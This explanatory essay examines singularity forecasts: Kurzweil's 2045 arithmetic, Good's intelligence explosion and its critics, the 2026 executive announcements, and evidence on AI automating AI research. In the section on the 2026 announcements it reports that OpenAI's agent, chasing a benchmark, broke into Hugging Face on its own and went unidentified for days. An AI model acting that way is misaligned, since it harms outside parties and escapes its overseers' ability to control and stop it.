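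The table gives rough dates for when one chip would match one human brain and when all chips together would match the brains of 8 billion people. The dates for one chip assume that chips get 36 percent faster each year. The dates for all chips assume that the total companies had bought by the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents, triples every year.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | One chip matches one brain | All AI chips match all brains |
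|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | already reached | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | already reached | 2031 |
| 10¹⁶ | about 2030 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁷ | about 2037 | 2035 |

The later dates for all chips are optimistic, because their combined computing power can keep tripling only if spending on chips grows much faster than the economy. The order of the two events also depends on the estimate for the brain. If a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, all chips together overtake all human brains before any single chip matches one brain, but neither event changes what the chips can do.

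### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil's date comes from comparing all machines with all people. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computation when he wrote, and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030.
3. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, the world will then add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second every year.
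4. A brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so 10 billion brains perform 10²⁶. Each year's new machines will equal the whole human race.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's spending will then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil puts the singularity at the point where each year's new machines have a billion times humanity's capacity. He does not call the early 2030s a singularity because he thinks intelligence will not have expanded enough by then.

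Kurzweil's forecast of spending has held up well, since the world now spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, but his forecast of prices has not. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If performance per dollar grows by 35 to 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ FLOP/s between 2095 and 2118. Nobody can forecast chip prices that far ahead, but the gap shows how much his date of 2045 depends on his assumption that growth keeps speeding up.

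The predicted date of the singularity also depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. Kurzweil calculated that if his estimate was a thousand times too low, the singularity would come about eight years later, and if it was a million times too low, about 15 years later. His higher estimate, 10¹⁹ for a simulation faithful to one person's personality, is a thousand times the figure he used, so it would put the singularity around 2053. At Epoch AI's growth rates, a thousandfold increase in computation would take 17 to 23 years.

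A larger problem is the choice of a billion. AI Impacts finds it unclear why upheaval should come at that ratio and not in the early 2030s, when machines as capable as the whole human race would be produced every year. It suggests that a billionfold advantage makes more sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. If Kurzweil had chosen a thousandfold, his own figures would have given a date several years earlier. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil keeps 2045 but gives a millionfold increase in human intelligence, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

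Kurzweil's definition of the singularity does not give a threshold either. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes it as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history, though growth would remain finite and only look infinite to people today. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), a reply to a critic, compares it to the event horizon around a black hole, which outsiders find difficult to see past. How far ahead people can see cannot be calculated from operations per second.

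In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and as fast as scientists today, who would do a millennium's work in a year and use some of it to make themselves more intelligent still. But the calculation that gives 2045 leaves out this feedback loop and uses only prices, spending and brains.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that each machine could design a better successor, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

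A chip that matched an average person would not meet Good's definition, because the average person cannot design a chip or train a language model. A system could also start the loop without meeting the definition, for example if it were better than any person at AI research but bad at cooking and diplomacy.

Whether the loop explodes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the idea, calls his version of the condition the proportionality thesis: a more intelligent system is always better at designing intelligent systems, in at least the same proportion. Suppose the first improvement makes a system 10 percent better at designing AI. The later improvements might then be smaller, equal or larger:

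| Each improvement, compared with the one before | Ability after 25 improvements | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth smaller | 2.5 times the original | levels off at about 2.7 times |
| The same, 10 percent | 11 times | keeps growing by 10 percent a step |
| A tenth larger | 2,700 times | grows faster with every step |

All three rows describe machines that improve themselves, and in one of them the process fizzles out before ability has even tripled.

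The length of each step matters too. At a year per step, the middle row takes 25 years to reach an elevenfold gain, slow enough for people to follow. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most people who predict an explosion therefore assume faster than exponential growth. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, because each doubling takes less time than the last.

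### Whether good ideas run out

Chalmers supports his thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so intelligence differs from the ability to design intelligent machines.

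Thorstad says that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, just as fish get harder to catch in a pond that is never restocked. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but the progress they got from a given amount of research fell by a factor of 18. AI researchers might think faster and remember more than people, but Thorstad argues that they would face the same problem.

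The history of chips can also support the case for a singularity. Progress continued for those 43 years because companies put in more labor and capital, but their eighteenfold increase works out to only about 7 percent a year. The world's total AI computing power has recently tripled each year. If AI systems could do research unaided, each new chip would add to the research effort, which might then grow far faster than ideas became harder to find. That depends on how well extra computing power substitutes for new ideas, and on whether AI research gets harder as quickly as chip design did. Nobody has measured either over many rounds of self-improvement.

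Ramez Naam has made a similar objection with numbers. He assumes that the effort needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2, or 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70 percent of the AI's own level. But by the same rule, the team would have needed four times as long to build that AI as to build one at its own level. If the AI also gets that much time, it can design a successor √(4 × 2), or 2.8, times as intelligent as the team, an improvement of 41 percent. The next two improvements are 19 and 9 percent, and the series levels off at 4 times the team's intelligence. Naam's assumption therefore rules out an explosion if time and hardware are fixed, but it allows a good deal of progress first.

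Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks could limit how much AI development speeds up. If nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In AI development, the slow tenth might be building a chip factory, waiting for a power plant or running an experiment that takes a month. A supporter of Good's argument can reply that a tenfold speedup is still large, since a decade of AI progress would take a year. The supporter can also hope that machines will eventually speed up the last tenth, though some physical steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, do not depend on how fast machines think.

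Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary prediction and that its defenders have not produced evidence to match, though he does not claim it is physically impossible. He recalls a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. He also concedes that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. He disputes the prediction that machine intelligence will grow by several orders of magnitude, until machines are as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Most of his arguments would not apply to machines that fell well short of this, which could still change the world a great deal.

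### Paul Allen and the problem of software

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed Kurzweil's date for different reasons, which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out. Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and he saw three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three were unlikely by 2045. He argued that brain science advances irregularly, and that the more scientists understand, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Copying a brain would require understanding how its parts behave, which he thought hardly anyone did. He also thought AI research was far from its goal and not improving exponentially.

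Kurzweil had already given part of an answer in his book, where he wrote that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year, and that working models followed soon after the data. In a 2011 reply to Allen, he added that the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome. Since the genome is far too small to specify every connection separately, he argued, most of the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns, and scientists need to understand only those.

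The point about the genome is correct but limited, because a short description can be very hard to work out, as the attempts to simulate the worm *C. elegans* show. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil never compared the growth in understanding with the growth in hardware, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time.

Allen's doubts about brain science look reasonable, but he also thought AI research was unlikely to improve fast, and it has since then. Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, but language models came from training on text.

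### The announcements of 2026

Several heads of technology companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was near. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew the most attention when he said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast published on July 25, according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). He expected it to be hugely positive for the world.

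Altman has usually meant something milder than Good did. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* cites Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for Good's loop. Altman wrote that this larval version was different from an AI rewriting its own code with no human involved. When asked whether he thought the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied, "No, and nor does Altman", since Altman's own forecasts put the necessary abilities years away.

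Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" on July 22, three days before the podcast appeared, without defining the term. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* that he was reacting to another user's list of recent events, which included several mathematical results and a break-in by OpenAI's software at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Musk seems to have used the word to mean a rapid run of breakthroughs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied that rapid progress is not itself the singularity.

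Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more careful. In May he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, so in his view the singularity is still to come.

Shivam reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, claimed in March that AI had effectively reached artificial general intelligence. Huang is sometimes listed with the other three, but he did not say that machines had begun to improve themselves without limit. The Week reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". The two statements are compatible, because a machine could match people at most tasks without starting to improve itself in this way.

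In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus thought the announcements failed every definition of the singularity he tested. People have not merged with AI through brain implants, which Kurzweil expects them to do. People can still foresee some of the future. No machine far surpasses every expert, as Good's definition requires. And technology has not escaped human control, because people could still switch the machines off, though they choose not to, mainly out of greed.

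The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case for that last point, because people can switch off a machine only if they know what it is doing. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes OpenAI's technology as hacking Hugging Face on its own. Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI launched the test, and that a physical firewall or the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. Both descriptions are partly right. The software was pursuing a benchmark that people had set, and it did not build a successor, so the incident was not an example of Good's loop. But TechCentral points out that nobody at OpenAI stopped it, because the company took days to identify its own agent as the intruder.

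Bostrom takes a middle position. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks AI still lacks continual learning. Like Kurzweil, he compares the singularity to a black hole, but his point is that someone who falls past the event horizon notices nothing at the moment of crossing, even though they can never return. If the singularity is like that, people living through it may be unable to tell when it began, and neither Altman's confidence nor Marcus's can settle the matter.

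### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Whether AI can improve itself is easier to check than whether history has reached a turning point. The writer and investor Steven Boykey Sidley and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, both told TechCentral that self-improvement is the right test for a singularity. Sidley believes that Anthropic's model Claude will design and write its next version with only limited human supervision, and that the singularity has therefore started. Rosman does not think AI has passed the test.

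Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI and did not find one.

The two findings fit together. If Claude took no time at all over its 26 percent and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go

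1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast

To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to take over half the work and finish it instantly. The calculation is crude, because AI can also help with work that people lead and run experiments nobody would otherwise have tried. But it shows how a company can hand over a quarter of its research to AI and still be far from an intelligence explosion. That could change quickly, because the same formula gives a tenfold increase in pace at a share of 90 percent.

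Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers support this conclusion. Its agents fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and Naam interprets the record as showing far slower progress than forecasts of an explosion require. The most recent evidence, METR's November 2026 update, shows that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, so choosing a good experiment may be the slow tenth of research that Thorstad warned about.

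All of these sources also report or allow for rapid improvement, so they describe a feedback loop that is still weak, without ruling out a stronger one. A stronger loop might be hard to detect at first. If AI were speeding up its own development, algorithms should improve faster than before, by more than extra staff and chips can explain. But Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and that range is too wide to show a modest speed-up.

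None of this evidence depends on whether one chip equals one brain. Anthropic and OpenAI use many thousands of chips to develop and run their models, and the question is how much of the research those models can do. An AI researcher that needed a thousand chips could still start Good's loop, while a chip that matched an ordinary person might contribute nothing to it. Once someone had built a system able to do the research alone, the number of chips it needed would limit how many copies could run at once. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run 20 million copies if each fitted on one chip, or 20,000 if each needed a thousand.
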